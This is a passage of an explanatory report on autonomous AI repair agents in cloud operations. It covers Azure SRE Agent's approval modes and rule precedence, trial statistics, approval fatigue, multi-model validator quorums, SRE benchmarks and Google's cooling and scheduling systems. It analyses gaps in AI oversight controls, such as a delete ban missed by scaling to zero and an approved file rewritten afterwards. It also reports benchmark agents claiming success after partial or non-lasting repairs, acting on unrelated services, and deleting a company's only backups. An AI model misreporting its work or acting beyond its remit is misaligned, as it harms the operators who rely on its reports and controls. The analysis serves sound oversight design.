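InfoQ quotes developers on Reddit who complained that the agent lacked a model of accountability. One asked whether it was the same agent that had "dropped a production environment last month", presumably confusing it with Kiro. Attributing each action to an operator addresses part of the complaint, since a company can find out who approved a change. But it also makes the approver easy to blame for a mistake that the agent proposed and explained convincingly.

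### Microsoft's Review and Autonomous modes

Azure SRE Agent has two run modes. In Review mode, it waits for a person to approve any action that requires approval. In Autonomous mode, the software approves those actions automatically. The customer separately sets which Azure resources the agent can access, and those permissions apply in both modes. For example, the agent can delete a database without a person's approval only if it is in Autonomous mode and its account has permission to delete that database.

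Microsoft's June 2026 guidance recommended Review mode for production incidents but listed Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which set how the agent handles incoming incidents. A team that agreed with the recommendation but kept the default would have let the agent make unattended repairs in production. Teams should therefore check the mode of each plan rather than assume it matches the recommendation.

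Several other controls can override the mode. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the software checks them in this order:

1. A hook is a script, or a second language model acting as a judge, that examines a proposed action in context. It can allow the action, deny it or ask a person, and its verdict settles the matter.
2. If no hook gives a verdict, the software looks for a tool access policy, a rule that allows, denies or asks about an action by matching the name of the tool and sometimes the text of the command.
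3. If no rule matches, the software checks whether the tool itself is marked as requiring approval.
4. For a tool with that mark, or an action that matches an "ask" rule, the run mode decides whether the agent waits.

Microsoft's sample rules concern `kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, and `az`, the one for Azure. They allow `kubectl get`, ask about `kubectl apply` and deny deletions through either tool. With no hooks, they would treat five actions on the online shop as follows:

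| Proposed action | Matching rule | Review | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods`, which lists running programs | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| `kubectl apply -f shop.yaml`, which installs new settings | Ask | Waits for a person | Runs |
| `kubectl delete deployment shop` | Deny | Blocked | Blocked |
| `kubectl scale deployment shop --replicas=0`, which stops every copy of the shop | None | Waits if the tool requires approval, otherwise runs | Runs |
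| A Python script that deletes the shop's database | None | Waits if the tool requires approval, otherwise runs | Runs |

The second row is the most likely to surprise an administrator. An "ask" rule is presumably meant to make the agent ask first, but in Autonomous mode the software approves the action automatically. Only a hook that asks will pause the agent in both modes, so any action that must always have a person's approval needs one.

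The last two rows have the same weakness as the shop's Terraform rules. A ban on commands that contain "delete" doesn't cover a command that shuts the shop down by reducing its copies to zero. Microsoft also notes that the patterns for shell commands don't match Python, which needs its own rules.

Even in Review mode, a tool runs without approval if it isn't marked as requiring approval and no rule or hook covers it. Before relying on Review, an administrator should check the list of tools and write a rule or hook for each one that can change something and isn't marked.

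Any user can also add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which takes precedence over an administrator's "ask" rule. Microsoft suggests the feature as a temporary override for an engineer on call. Its example allows `kubectl apply -f deploy.yaml`. This command names the file without specifying its contents, so if the agent rewrites `deploy.yaml` after the engineer has read it, the rule still matches and the agent can apply the new version without approval.

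A hook can override an administrator's "deny" rule, although a user's "allow" rule cannot. If a hook that uses a language model wrongly allows a deletion, the software skips the "deny" rule. Only administrators can create hooks, and the software logs each override, so the risk comes mainly from a poorly written hook. A company that wants a ban without exceptions has to remove the permission from the agent's Azure account.

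These rules give a team two ways to introduce unattended action. It can switch to Autonomous mode and deny the operations it considers dangerous, or stay in Review mode and allow a few operations it considers safe. The second is better for production because, if the team forgets to write a rule for an operation, the agent will usually ask for approval in Review mode but will carry out the operation in Autonomous mode.

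When people cannot sign in, an agent that needs approval stops making changes, which may delay a repair, while an unattended agent continues. If the usual sign-in service fails, AWS customers can open the agent's web application through the AWS console instead, but many could not sign in to that console during the October 2025 outage.

### What two to four weeks of observation can show

Microsoft advises customers to observe the agent for two to four weeks before allowing unattended action. This is sensible, but the number of cases matters more than the number of weeks. A team with ten incidents a week would collect 20 to 40 proposals in that time.

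Suppose the shop sees 40 proposals and all of them are correct. The agent's true error rate may still be well above zero, because an agent that is sometimes wrong can be right 40 times in a row. If each proposal is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct proposals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

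For *n* = 40, *p* is about 7.2%. An agent that makes a mistake in one case in 14 would have a 5% chance of completing the trial without an error. At ten proposals a week, that error rate would produce about three mistakes a month. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a quick estimate of *p*, which here is 7.5%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and similar. Independence means that one correct answer does not make the next one more likely. If the same memory leak causes 30 of the 40 incidents, and the agent proposes the same restart each time, the shop has learned little more than it would have from one of them. Similarity means that the same *p* applies to every case, which is doubtful when the cases include different kinds of repair. The shop can deal with part of this problem by calculating the bound for each kind:

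| Kind of repair | Correct proposals, no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a program | 30 | 9.5% |
| Increase a database's memory | 8 | 31% |
| Switch to the standby database | 2 | 78% |
| All together | 40 | 7.2% |

Readers can't tell from the combined figure how little the shop knows about the standby switch, which is also the repair that could lose orders if it goes wrong. An agent that gets most switches wrong could still get two right.

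Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 correct cases in a row, or about seven months at the shop's rate. Getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The very large network Malik describes has that many incidents in a day, but most companies will never have that many for any single kind of repair. One mistake among the 40 would raise the bound to about 11%, although the team might learn more from that mistake than from the 39 correct proposals.

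A short trial can also miss rare conditions. A four-week trial in spring does not cover the shop's Christmas traffic, and the defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage went unnoticed for more than three months. The vendor may replace the model after the trial, and the AWS agent also stores memories from past investigations, so the agent in week ten may differ from the one the team observed.

The trial is reliable only if reviewers correctly judge whether the agent was right. A restart often stops an alarm without fixing the cause, and a busy engineer may record that as a success. If reviewers notice only half of the agent's mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate after 40 apparent successes is about 14%, twice the figure the shop calculated.

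AWS has added features that could produce more cases. Since June 2026, customers have been able to record whether an investigation was accurate and track the results over time, and in November AWS documented a way to replay past investigations. Replaying old incidents with known causes tests the agent's diagnoses faster than waiting for new incidents, provided the agent's memory doesn't already contain the answers. Replaying an incident cannot show whether the proposed repair would have worked, because the system has changed since then.

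Unattended action can be reasonable even with a bound of 7% or 9.5%. Restarting one of 20 web servers unnecessarily does the shop almost no harm, and waiting for approval might do more. After the 30 correct proposals, the shop could reasonably allow such restarts, with a limit on how many servers the agent can restart in an hour. It has no similar justification for allowing the standby switch without approval. The shop should therefore decide separately for each kind of repair. Microsoft's "allow" rules support this if the pattern is narrow enough, whereas switching to Autonomous mode also permits every other action that no rule denies.

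### Approval fatigue

If a company requires approval for every action, its engineers may stop reading what they approve. If each of the 3,000 daily incidents in Malik's network produced one proposal that took a minute to read carefully, reading them all would take 50 hours a day. Malik reports that engineers ignored excessive advice. This is field evidence of the problem, but it comes from one organisation and concerns advice in general, so we can't use it to estimate how many harmful changes tired engineers approve.

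In controlled experiments on visual search, people who look for a target in a series of images, such as a weapon in X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. An operator who reads commands may behave differently, but the situation is similar because a good agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

If reviewers do become less attentive as mistakes become rarer, a more accurate agent improves safety by less than the drop in its error rate implies. For example, if an agent is wrong 7% of the time and reviewers miss three in ten of its mistakes, about 2.1% of its proposals are wrong and go through. If a newer model is wrong 1% of the time but reviewers miss nine in ten of its mistakes, that figure is 0.9%. The agent's mistakes fall by about 86%, but the mistakes that reach production fall by only about 57%. These miss rates are invented, and a company would have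 to measure its own.

In InfoQ, Corey Quinn of The Duckbill Group jokes that customers are paying for AI to do the job of their engineer on call at 2 a.m. Under AWS's approval rule, someone still has to wake up to approve the repair, and will probably read the proposal less carefully than at noon. The agent may have saved that engineer an hour of diagnosis, but this helps only if the engineer spends some of the hour checking the result.

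A broader approval would spare the operator a series of prompts for related operations, but it would also grant wider credentials. AWS's documentation of approval decisions gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels. A tired operator has most reason to press "Approve Broader". Running a mitigation plan in stages is a safer compromise if each stage groups related steps and the operator sees the result of one stage before starting the next.

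Dropping the prompts for harmless actions would help more. If 45 of the shop's 50 weekly prompts are about restarting single web servers, allowing those restarts in advance leaves five prompts a week, and an engineer can spend ten minutes on each. Each of those prompts should state what the change could break and how to reverse it, and should include evidence that the agent did not write.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are paying attention, because a team that approves 99% of proposals may have an excellent agent or careless reviewers. Airports test their luggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images. A company could similarly show engineers an occasional faulty proposal, such as a resize aimed at the wrong database, and discard the request if they approve it. The share of planted proposals that engineers approve estimates the share of real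 mistakes they miss. With 20 planted proposals, the estimate would be rough, but the company would probably learn more about its approval step from it than from a year of logged approvals.

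## An autonomous repair agent in a large network, and how reliable such agents are

If engineers cannot read every proposal carefully, software has to do most of the checking. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that works this way. It repairs routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in a production cloud network, and it handles approved categories of incident without human involvement.

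### How one repair proceeds

Suppose a link between two routers starts to lose data. Four agents handle the incident in turn:

1. The intake agent classifies the incident, adds the layout and history of that part of the network, and decides whether the system can handle this type of fault at all.
2. The planning agent picks the most likely cause and writes a plan, here to take the link out of service and reset it. The plan states what counts as success and when to abort.
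3. The execution agent locks the devices, records their current state and carries out the steps one at a time, checking each result before it continues.
4. The verification agent tests the link, compares the devices with the state the plan predicted, and watches for a relapse over a set period. If a test fails, the system restores the saved configuration automatically.

If an agent does not respond in time, the system calls a person. The plans come from playbooks, which the system builds by observing how engineers resolve incidents and then tests against historical data. The system therefore mostly repeats repairs that people have made before.

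Malik concedes that language models vary too much from run to run for safety-critical work, and adds two constraints. The first is structured output, which requires the model to fill in a form with fixed fields, such as device, action and limit. Software can reject a form with a missing field, but a complete form that names the wrong router would still pass. The second is a deterministic check, a program that always gives the same result for the same plan, as the rules for the shop's Terraform plan did.

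Before acting, the system also predicts the blast radius. It checks which services and customers depend on the device, whether the remaining equipment can carry the load, and whether other operations in progress would add to the damage. If the predicted blast radius exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person. Suppose four equal links each run at 60% of capacity. Removing one raises the other three to 80%, which is acceptable, but removing a second would require the remaining two to run at 120%. The system should therefore allow the first repair and block a second until the first has finished.

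Such a prediction is accurate only if the map of the network it uses is accurate. In the Microsoft 365 outage, a separate fault caused the barriers between groups of servers to fail, so a prediction that relied on those barriers would have been far too small. The execution agent checks whether each step fails, but the procedure doesn't require canarying, which would mean trying a repair on a small share of the devices first.

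The agent gains authority separately for each category of incident. If failures in one category pass a threshold, the agent loses some of its authority in that category. If failures rise across all categories, it can go back to only giving advice. At the highest of the five levels, the agent may also refine its own procedures.

### What "zero critical incidents" leaves out

The reported results are impressive, but most of them lack a number that a reader would need in order to interpret them.

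| Outcome that Malik reports | What is missing |
|---|---|
| More than 90% of well-understood incidents resolved without a person | The number of incidents, and the share of all incidents that are well understood |
| Resolution a hundred times faster, from hours to minutes | Whether the incidents that people handled were equally easy |
| Unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none visible to customers | How often the system applied the wrong repair to a real fault |
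| No action exceeded its predicted blast radius | How large the predictions were |
| "Zero critical incidents" | A definition of critical, the number of actions, and the rate for engineers doing the same work |

The speed is plausible. In his history of network operations, Malik put the average repair time for a common fault at 10.2 hours, so a repair a hundred times faster would take about six minutes. Much of the time saved probably comes from not waiting for a person, as with Kirubakaran and colleagues' data pipelines.

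The safety claim depends heavily on how many actions the agent took, but Malik says only that the deployment lasted "multiple months". When no incidents have been observed, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate. Zero critical incidents in 1,000 actions is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or three a day at 1,000 actions a day. Zero in 100,000 actions would lower the limit to about one a month at the same pace.

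Malik explains "zero critical incidents" as meaning that no potentially harmful action reached production without appropriate verification. This would still be true if an action passed verification and then did harm. Malik writes as an engineer at the company, and he cites no outside audit or public data that could be used to check the figures.

### Several models vote on one change

Fixed checks often miss changes that are harmful only in context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that has to free disk space. It finds a directory named `/backups/active/`, takes "active" to mean backups still being written, and deletes the contents. The directory held the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent had permission to run the command, and a typical rule would have allowed it.

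The suggested remedy is to have several language models judge each proposal before it runs. The agent submits its evidence and a contract listing the exact operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. Software scores the risk and selects two, four or seven validators, which are models from different families with different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Each validator reads the contract, the evidence and a copy of the relevant system state, then votes. Validators have no network access and cannot change anything.

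The software weights each vote by the validator's expertise and confidence score, which it corrects using the validator's past record. The proposal passes if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no validator in a critical role rejects it with high confidence. A separate program then verifies the signed votes and makes the change, which no other program has permission to do.

The risk score *R* lies between 0 and 1:

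*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*), where *R*₀ = max(*BP*, *γI*, *λD*)

*B* is the share of the infrastructure affected, *P* the privilege required, *I* the irreversibility, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *U* the uncertainty of the evidence. The company sets the three weights, *η*, *γ* and *λ*, which are all 1 in these examples. Deleting the backups might have *B* = 0.05, *P* = 0.6, *I* = 1 and *D* = 0.8. The three terms are 0.03, 1 and 0.8. Their maximum is 1, the highest possible risk, whereas their average is 0.61. Adding a few web servers might have an *R*₀ of 0.1. But if the agent worked from old measurements and *U* is 0.5, the risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the proposal gets a stricter review.

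Each vote also applies to one numbered version of the resources involved. If anything else changes them first, the votes expire. This would deal with the outdated approvals discussed earlier, as long as every change goes through the same gate.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios involving Kubernetes, databases and access rights. They used 100 to calibrate the system and left the ambiguous cases out of the main results. That left 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, and they ran each one five times.

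| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in Open Policy Agent | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several validators using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Validators with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The last row corresponds to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. The median check took 1.45 seconds and cost about half a cent for low-risk changes, and took 4.12 seconds and cost about eight cents for high-risk ones. A thousand high-risk checks a day would cost about $80. Two seconds of delay hardly matters when an agent edits a firewall, but it would make the method too slow for routing individual requests.

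The comparison somewhat favours the mixed group. The single-model group used a compact model, while the mixed group could include two frontier models, so better models, rather than diversity, may explain part of the difference. He and Yu also wrote both the hazards and the reviewers' roles. For example, one hazard is the loss of the last backup, and one reviewer's role is to check backups. When they replaced the specialised roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. If a company's next accident fits none of the roles, its rate of unsafe approvals may be closer to 14.8% than to 0.3%.

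### Why agreement can mislead

Two models can miss the same bad changes. If each model misses 10% of bad changes, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 10% when their mistakes are identical.

Most pairs lie somewhere in between. Let *p* be the share that each checker misses and *ρ* the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

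*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. He and Yu simulated the same effect for their groups of validators by resampling the recorded votes.

| Correlation *ρ* | Two checkers that each miss 10% | Mixed validators | Validators using one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 2.6% | 18.8% |
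| 1 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 21.0% |

The measured 0.3% falls between the first two rows, which suggests that the mixed validators rarely made the same mistakes on these scenarios. We don't know whether that holds for real incidents. Different models are trained on much of the same public text, which may include the same bad advice about a database setting. He and Yu cite a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, who found that even programs written independently to do the same job can fail together.

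Adding checkers does not solve this. Suppose every available model misses the same 8% of bad changes, and each checker independently misses another 2%. Two checkers together then miss just over 8%. Ten checkers still miss 8%, although ten approvals look far more convincing than two.

For critical decisions, Malik's system requires agreement between several "independent model invocations". Malik does not say whether these are different models or repeated runs of one. Repeated runs would catch occasional errors but not an error that the model makes every time.

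Misleading text in a log can also misdirect both the agent and any checker that reads it. A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first, such as a fixed rule, a measurement from another source or a trial on one device. The fixed rules in He and Yu's experiment missed a third of the unsafe changes, but a rule that bans public database ports does not depend on any model's judgement.

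### Finding the cause and repairing the fault

Benchmarks provide some of the information the deployment report lacks, because researchers choose the faults and count every attempt. The main ones in 2025 were AIOpsLab and ITBench, which let an agent investigate and repair a running test system. Both were easy to pass, because repairs passed in AIOpsLab if every service was running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert stopped. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that a loop that just kept restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without removing the defect.

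Clark and colleagues built 90 problems, including disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, and graded the diagnosis and the repair separately. Their best agent overall was Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. In every 100 runs without distractions, its first diagnosis was right in about 73, and it repaired the fault in 61 of those. In the other 27, its first diagnosis was wrong, but it still repaired the fault in 15, either because a standard remedy happened to work or because it tried again when the symptoms persisted. About a fifth of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong first diagnosis.

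Every agent made fewer correct diagnoses when there were unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some then set aside evidence of the real cause because it did not fit their initial explanation. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28% of the failures whose types were new to the benchmark, compared with 61% of the problems taken from the two older benchmarks.

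Newer models do better, but the tests have also become stricter. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 repair tasks, each with one to three faults, in working copies of a shop, a business management program and a chat service. Each agent had an hour. Afterwards, the grading software kept sending traffic to check that the service had recovered, and restarted the affected parts or triggered the fault again to check that the repair lasted. It also checked that the data was intact and that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to change. Averaged over all settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and the weakest model passed 26%.

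By the study's count of verdicts, the service recovered in 2,129 of 3,000 runs, but 990 of those 2,129 failed the second set of checks. Nearly half of the apparent repairs therefore either didn't last or broke something else. The proportion is approximate because the study's totals differ slightly between passages.

In 1,638 runs, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but it still failed in 672 of them. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too soon, for example while a backlog was still clearing or while duplicate records remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often because it kept adjusting a setting that was already right. On tasks with more than one fault, agents repaired only some of the faults in 595 runs and declared the job complete in 549 of those runs.

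In a separate test, Fu and colleagues had a hidden process restore the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success. Each time, it had tried a database write that worked just before the fault returned. The observation period in Malik's system addresses this mistake if it lasts longer than the fault takes to return.

Real incidents also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and removed each after four to twelve minutes. It called the agents every two minutes. The best method correctly located 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% in time. The pace was deliberately harsher than a normal hour in production. The tests used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of under $8 per run, so the results do not show what the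 strongest models can do.

Tian and colleagues also compared each agent with doing nothing. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods that use a language model left users worse off, and the worst degraded 50% more traffic than doing nothing. Those five methods helped with the other model. The traffic figures are noisy because they average only three runs. One simple agent aimed 22% of its actions at services outside the incident it was treating with Kimi K2.5, and 35% with the other model.

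Few of these benchmarks also test people. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

These results are compatible with Malik's 90%, which covers familiar faults with tested playbooks. His system can also hand a difficult case to an engineer, whereas an agent that gave up in Incident-Arena failed the task. The designers of Incident-Arena also chose faults that they expected frontier models to find hard.

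### From a success rate to wrong changes per day

A success rate is easier to judge after multiplying the error rate by the number of changes. At 1,000 changes a day:

| Share of changes that are right | Expected wrong changes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50 a day |
| 99% | 10 a day |
| 99.9% | 1 a day |
| 99.99% | 1 every ten days |
| 99.999% | 1 every hundred days |

If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of at least one wrong change on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Malik's limit of 5% for unnecessary repairs would allow up to 50 a day. That may be tolerable if each one resets a router whose neighbour can carry the traffic, but one wrong deletion a day would not be.

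Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily proposals are unsafe. At the rates He and Yu measured, an agent that reviews its own work would let through nearly two of them a day, while the mixed validators would let through about one a month. If the validators' mistakes were fully correlated, they would let through almost one a day. They would also reject about 31 safe changes a day. At ten minutes each, an engineer would need about five hours to review these, so the company would still need human reviewers.

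An average also doesn't show whether the mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra attempted each task 15 times, and it passed every attempt on three tasks and none on four others. A company could let it handle the first group unattended and call an engineer for the second, but only if the agent or its operators can tell in advance which kind of fault they have. Malik's system is designed to do this by estimating its own confidence and flagging incidents that look unlike earlier ones, but he does not report how often it fails to flag such an incident.

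## Google's data centres: automatic cooling and a scheduling rule engineers can read

Google has used AI to run its data centres in two ways that differ from having a language model choose repairs during an incident. In 2018 it announced that neural networks, whose reasoning nobody can read, were adjusting the cooling at several sites within limits that operators set. Later it had a language model write, in advance, a short rule that helps decide which machine runs each job. A programmer can read this rule in a minute.

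### How the cooling controller worked

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators, who decided whether to use them. DeepMind reported a 40% cut in the cooling bill. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The next version therefore controlled the cooling directly. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) describes it as managing the cooling at several sites "all by itself".

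The controller repeated the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. Software discarded combinations whose effects were too uncertain, or that would break the operators' limits.
4. It sent the best remaining combination to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked the instructions against its own limits and carried them out.

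The second check did not depend on the neural networks, so it could stop a bad instruction even if their predictions were wrong, but it could only enforce limits that someone had written down.

Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and it switched off automatically if it broke a safety limit. The ordinary control rules, which were still installed at each site, then took over gradually. This kind of fallback suits cooling because a poor setting usually does its harm slowly and the old setting still works afterwards, but it would not restore a database that an agent had deleted.

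### Measuring uncertainty

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest account of the uncertainty check. It describes a later trial of a similar algorithm, conducted with Trane, a maker of building controls, on a university campus and in a commercial building. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its actions which ones score best, in this case those that use the least energy.

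They trained several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about a setting, the prediction is uncertain. Let *μ* be the average prediction, *σ* the spread between the networks and *u* the limit. A setting passes if

*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

where *α* sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 8°C and *α* is 2:

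| Setting | Predicted peak, with spread | Cautious estimate | Predicted power, with spread | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 ± 0.2°C | 7.6°C, passes | 500 ± 5 kW | 510 kW |
| B | 7.0 ± 0.8°C | 8.6°C, rejected | 450 ± 10 kW | Not considered |
| C | 7.4 ± 0.1°C | 7.6°C, passes | 490 ± 20 kW | 530 kW |

The controller picks A. It rejects B, which has the lowest predicted temperature, because the networks' predictions for B differ. C would probably use less power than A, but that prediction is less certain.

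The controller occasionally experiments by subtracting the uncertainty from the power estimate instead of adding it. This gives 490 kW for A and 450 kW for C, so the controller is more likely to try C and learn from the result. The temperature check still applies.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer, like the validators that share a mistake. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records, collected under existing rules that kept many settings constant. Their models often predicted energy use well without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing between them. An ordinary accuracy score did not reveal this, so the team had to test whether the predictions changed by a plausible amount when a setting changed, for example when the chilled water was half a degree Fahrenheit warmer.

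### What the savings were compared with

| System | Reported saving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google, direct control, 2018 | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months | The sites' performance before AI control |
| University campus, 2022 | 9% | Trane's rules, on alternating days |
| Commercial building, 2022 | 13% | Trane's rules, on alternating days |

These figures cover only cooling, which is part of a data centre's energy use. Gamble and Gao measured energy per unit of cooling, which accounts for changes in the amount of heat to remove, but milder weather or better equipment could still explain part of the gain. They kept the controller within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

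The 2022 comparison is stronger because Luo and colleagues switched between the two controllers daily for about three months, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so the saving over an average building might be larger. The daily switching also ran the backup controller regularly, which is useful because a backup that has not run for a year may have faults.

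The hardest part was writing down the limits. Building managers could easily recognise a violation but could not list every one in advance. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on their effects, such as water temperatures. Some combinations of these limits left no permitted setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the controller returned control to the existing rules when it had no safe action. The controller had to predict the effects of its settings, so it sometimes broke the limits on effects, about as often as Trane's rules did. In some cases the limit was too tight, and the engineers changed it.

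Companies have used learned cooling elsewhere too. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a system for the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and one in a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe. The 2024 review classifies Google's own controller as reinforcement learning, but the 2026 survey does not count it as more than predictive control without a public primary source. The checks and the fallback would work the same way in either case.

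### How a language model searched for a scheduling rule

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no more jobs fit and those processors are stranded. Choosing a better machine for each job leaves less capacity stranded.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how Google DeepMind searched for a better rule. AlphaEvolve combines language models with an evaluator, a program that runs each proposal and scores it. Engineers supply a working program, mark the part that may change and write the evaluator. The search then repeats four steps:

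1. Software picks an earlier program from a database, along with others that may provide ideas.
2. A language model receives these programs and their scores, and proposes an edit.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The new program and its score go into the database.

Most edits can be useless, because the evaluator filters them out. For the scheduler, an early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in production, and the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past jobs and capacity from Google's data centres. The team then tested the best rule on recent data that the search had not used, and installed it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. For a company with 100,000 identical machines, that would equal 700 more.

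By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update, gives no new figure for the scheduler but describes other uses, including one that cut the extra data Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to a post by Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

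### What the rule does

For each machine that could run a job, the rule calculates two shares. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and a higher score is better. The two ratios add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule avoids machines where the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory:

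| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score | Left after the job starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 cores, 24 GB |
| 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 cores, 8 GB |
| 4 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | Nothing |
| 5 cores, 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 1 core, 32 GB |

The rule ranks the last machine worst, as it should, because the job would strand most of that machine's memory. The third result is more surprising, because the rule ranks that machine below two with room to spare, even though the job would fit it exactly and strand nothing.

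Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and only then uses the rule, along with other objectives, to rank them. A mistake in the rule can therefore lead to a poor placement, but it can't put the job on a machine that can't run it.

### Why Google chose readable code

Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to rank the machines, because AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They don't publish the comparison. Because the readable option also performed better, we can't tell from this choice how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

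Engineers can easily check and change a rule this short. They can work out a disputed placement by hand, as in the table. They can see that a job requesting no memory would make the rule divide by zero, and check whether Borg ever receives one. If exact fits turn out to matter, they can add a line for them and run the simulator again. A neural network has no equivalent line to edit, so engineers would have to retrain it and test whether its other decisions had changed.

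The code is readable, but its variable names can mislead. The published version calls *c* and *m* `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. They represent what the job takes, though "residual" usually means what is left over. An engineer who trusted the names would conclude that the rule packs machines as tightly as possible, when the first two terms do the opposite.

### Why it works, and for which workloads

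Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested whether rules from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, are readable. The rules were for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrived. By their strict standard, a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results.

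One rule found by FunSearch packs items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150. It puts an item in a bin if that leaves at most 7 units of space, and otherwise chooses a bin that will have more than 21 left. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with 15 left can't take another item and the space is wasted. But this explanation depends on facts about the items that do not appear in the code. With fewer than 90 items, the rule did worse on average than choosing the fullest bin with room for the item, because too few items arrived later to fill the space it had saved.

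Another rule was only a few lines long but much harder to understand, partly because one line subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez had to treat it as a black box and work out its behaviour by comparing its choices with those of a simpler rule. It usually opens a new bin rather than leave less than about 20 units free in an existing one, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. Their own rule, with two adjustable numbers, did slightly better on both tasks. The FunSearch rules also performed poorly when the item sizes changed.

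Google's rule is easier to follow than that one, and an engineer can predict any single score. Predicting the effect of millions of placements is harder, because each one changes the free capacity left for the next job. Engineers can't tell from the code why favouring roomy machines strands less capacity overall. The result presumably depends on Google's mix of jobs, which can change.

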